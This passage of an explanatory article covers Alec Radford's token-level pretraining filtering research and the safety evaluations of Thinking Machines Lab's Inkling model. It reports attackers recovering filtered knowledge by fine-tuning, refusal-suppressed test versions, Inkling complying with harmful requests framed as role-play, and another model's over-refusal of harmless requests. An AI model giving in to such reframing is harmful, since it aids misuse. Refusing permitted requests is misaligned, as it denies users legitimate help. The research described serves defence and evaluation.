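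Some later text also got through the filters, so talkie can give a few details about the Second World War and the United Nations. That could make it look better at forecasting than it is. The team also used Anthropic's Claude models to help train talkie for conversation, which gave it some modern traits, such as an earlier version's tendency to answer in lists.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out

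Radford's February 2026 paper with Neil Rathi also concerns which data a model should be trained on. Developers usually train a finished model to refuse dangerous requests, but the dangerous knowledge remains, and people can often recover it with clever prompts or further training. Rathi and Radford tried to prevent a model from acquiring such knowledge by filtering its pre-training data. They lacked the resources to train models large enough to have dangerous skills, so they used medicine as a stand-in. They aimed to produce a model with very little medical knowledge but the usual knowledge of biology and everything else.

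Rathi and Radford removed individual tokens, where earlier researchers had removed whole documents, because a useful article may contain only a sentence or two of unwanted material. They first labelled medical passages in a sample of text, using a tool that picks out recognisable concepts inside an existing model. They then trained a small classifier that needed little compute on those labels and ran it over the whole pre-training collection. Finally, they trained models of between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. Some models could read the medical tokens but did not learn to predict them, while others received a blank placeholder instead.

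The placeholder worked better. In the largest model it caused what the paper calls a 7,000-fold slowdown, meaning that an unfiltered model could predict medical text equally well with about 1/7,000 of the computing. Removing whole documents caused a slowdown of about 30-fold. These multiples somewhat exaggerate the practical difference, because a model's predictions improve slowly as computing grows, so a moderate loss of skill becomes a very large multiple. The exam results are easier to interpret. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, slightly worse in biology, and no noticeably worse in other subjects.

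The method would be particularly useful for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Rathi and Radford simulated an attacker by training models on medical text to restore the missing knowledge. With the largest model, restoring it took 13 times as much text after token removal as after a leading method for erasing knowledge from a finished model. The filtered model was also easier to control. After the same refusal training, it declined medical questions about twice as often as an unfiltered model, without becoming noticeably more reluctant to answer ordinary ones.

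The paper is promising, but it doesn't show that the method would work on the most advanced models. Those models have far more than 1.8 billion parameters, and might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that a filter misses or from documents a user supplies. Even a small increase in labelling errors made filtering much less effective. Some knowledge is both useful and dangerous, so Rathi and Radford suggest giving the public a filtered model and trusted users an unfiltered one. They recommend filtering as one safeguard among several.

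### Who helped with the research

Radford's recent research has much more visible links to Anthropic than to Thinking Machines Lab. Anthropic and Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, supported talkie with money and computing. The project's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, describes talkie as a non-profit and lists Levine and Radford as members. Anthropic's fellowship programme and MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, supported Rathi's work on the filtering paper.

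Neither work lists Thinking Machines Lab in its affiliations, funders or acknowledgements. The filtering paper's acknowledgements mention work "over the course of the summer", presumably that of 2025, only a few months after the company listed Radford as an adviser. They also include thanks to Ilya Sutskever for feedback, so Radford was still in touch with at least one former OpenAI colleague.

John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines Lab, is one of 33 people thanked for "helpful discussions" about talkie. This suggests that he was in contact with Radford or one of Radford's co-authors around the time of the project. But the acknowledgement is for Schulman's help with talkie, not for anything Radford may have told him about the company's models. Schulman and Radford had also been colleagues at OpenAI for about eight years, so they had reason to talk without any advisory agreement.

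### What the company promised and released

Thinking Machines Lab makes three safety commitments, which are to prevent misuse, share safe practice and support outside alignment research. It qualifies only the first, which it plans to meet "while maximizing users' freedom". On its homepage, the lab favours learning from tests and real use. It expects deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave and monitoring after release to remain valuable for more capable systems.

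The company's first product, Tinker, is a service for fine-tuning, which means further training an existing model for a particular purpose. It opened to a limited group on 1 October 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Thinking Machines launches Tinker language model fine-tuning service* (2025), and became generally available that December. Customers choose an open-weight model, supply the data and write the training procedure, and the company runs it on its own machines. To reduce the cost, Tinker trains a small set of additional parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged, which lets several customers share the same hardware.

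Tinker helps somewhat with the third commitment. Thinking Machines Lab named Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, among the early users. Redwood had trained a model on problems in AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they can't be trusted. But Tinker is for fine-tuning, a form of post-training, which was more Schulman's speciality than Radford's, so it is unlikely to show Radford's influence.

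Inkling, the company's first language model, is a better place to look because the company pre-trained it from scratch. The company trained it on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video, and released it with open weights on 15 July 2026. It has 975 billion parameters but uses only 41 billion of them for each token. Most of its layers contain 256 small networks called experts, of which the model selects six for each token, along with two that are always in use. This design greatly reduces the computation needed to run such a large model.

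In its announcement of Inkling, Thinking Machines Lab acknowledged that the model isn't the strongest available and presented it as a good base for customization. A smaller version, Inkling-Small, followed two weeks later. In early tests it equalled or beat the larger model on many benchmarks, which the company attributed to better pre-training data and methods. Radford could have helped with this improvement, but the company's own researchers also do such work routinely.

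According to the announcement, the company trained Inkling to follow an internal specification and paid outside testers to check the results. One test, FORTRESS, mixes harmful requests about weapons and violence with harmless ones that look similar. Inkling scored 78.0% on the harmful requests and 95.9% on the harmless ones. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 96.0% on the harmful requests but only 55.1% on the harmless ones, because it refused many of them. By this measure, Inkling favoured users' freedom more than Fable 5 did, as the company had promised. Among the open-weight models compared, Inkling had the best score on harmful requests, narrowly ahead of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra at 77.6%.

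Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) gives more detail on the risks. Some tests used versions of the model with refusals suppressed, to estimate what it could do without its safeguards. The company concluded that Inkling posed no risk of "material uplift" beyond what other open-weight models already offered. A model could meet this relative standard and still be as dangerous as the worst of those models. The company acknowledges that Inkling sometimes goes along with harmful requests framed indirectly or as role-play, and it advises developers to add separate filters, though someone who downloads the model to misuse it can ignore that advice.

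The company's record on openness is mixed. It released Inkling's full weights and code for fine-tuning, but described its safety specification as internal. Willison (2026) found Inkling's model card much shorter than those of other American laboratories, and saw "almost nothing of interest" in the accompanying document on training data.

Radford's name does not appear in the Inkling announcement, the model card or the text that launched Tinker. The names of Murati and Schulman, who certainly had a part in the work, do not appear either.

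### Shared interests and missing credits

Training data is the most promising common interest. The model card mentions filtering data to "advance safety", among other purposes. Thinking Machines Lab's *Training Data Documentation* dates the start of the company's data collection to 2025, the year it listed Radford as an adviser. But neither document describes filtering token by token, and Rathi and Radford note that most leading laboratories already do some basic safety filtering.

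A similarity is useful evidence of advice only if it would have been much less likely without that advice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95% of labs would filter their data for safety without Radford's help and 99% would with it. Learning that a lab filters its data would then raise the odds that he advised it by only about 4%.

Token-level filtering is less common, so it would be a stronger sign if Inkling's developers had used it. They could still have taken the idea from the paper, which came out five months before Inkling. If they had adopted the method before the paper came out, that would be stronger evidence, although Rathi or someone else who knew of the project could have told them about it.

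Open publication is weaker evidence, because the company promised it at its launch in February 2025 and, according to Reuters, appointed Radford later. Talkie and Inkling also share a permissive licence, Apache 2.0, but it is a standard choice for open software. Both teams used other developers' models in post-training, but this doesn't suggest that they worked together. Levine and colleagues used Claude, while Thinking Machines Lab began with data from models including the Chinese company Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, as Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported.

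The missing credits are equally weak evidence that Radford gave no advice. A company that doesn't name its chief executive or chief scientist in a model announcement would probably leave out even an adviser who had helped a lot. Acknowledgements in research papers usually cover only help with that paper. And if Radford had persuaded Murati's team to abandon a poor dataset or an unpromising design, Inkling would show no trace of that advice.
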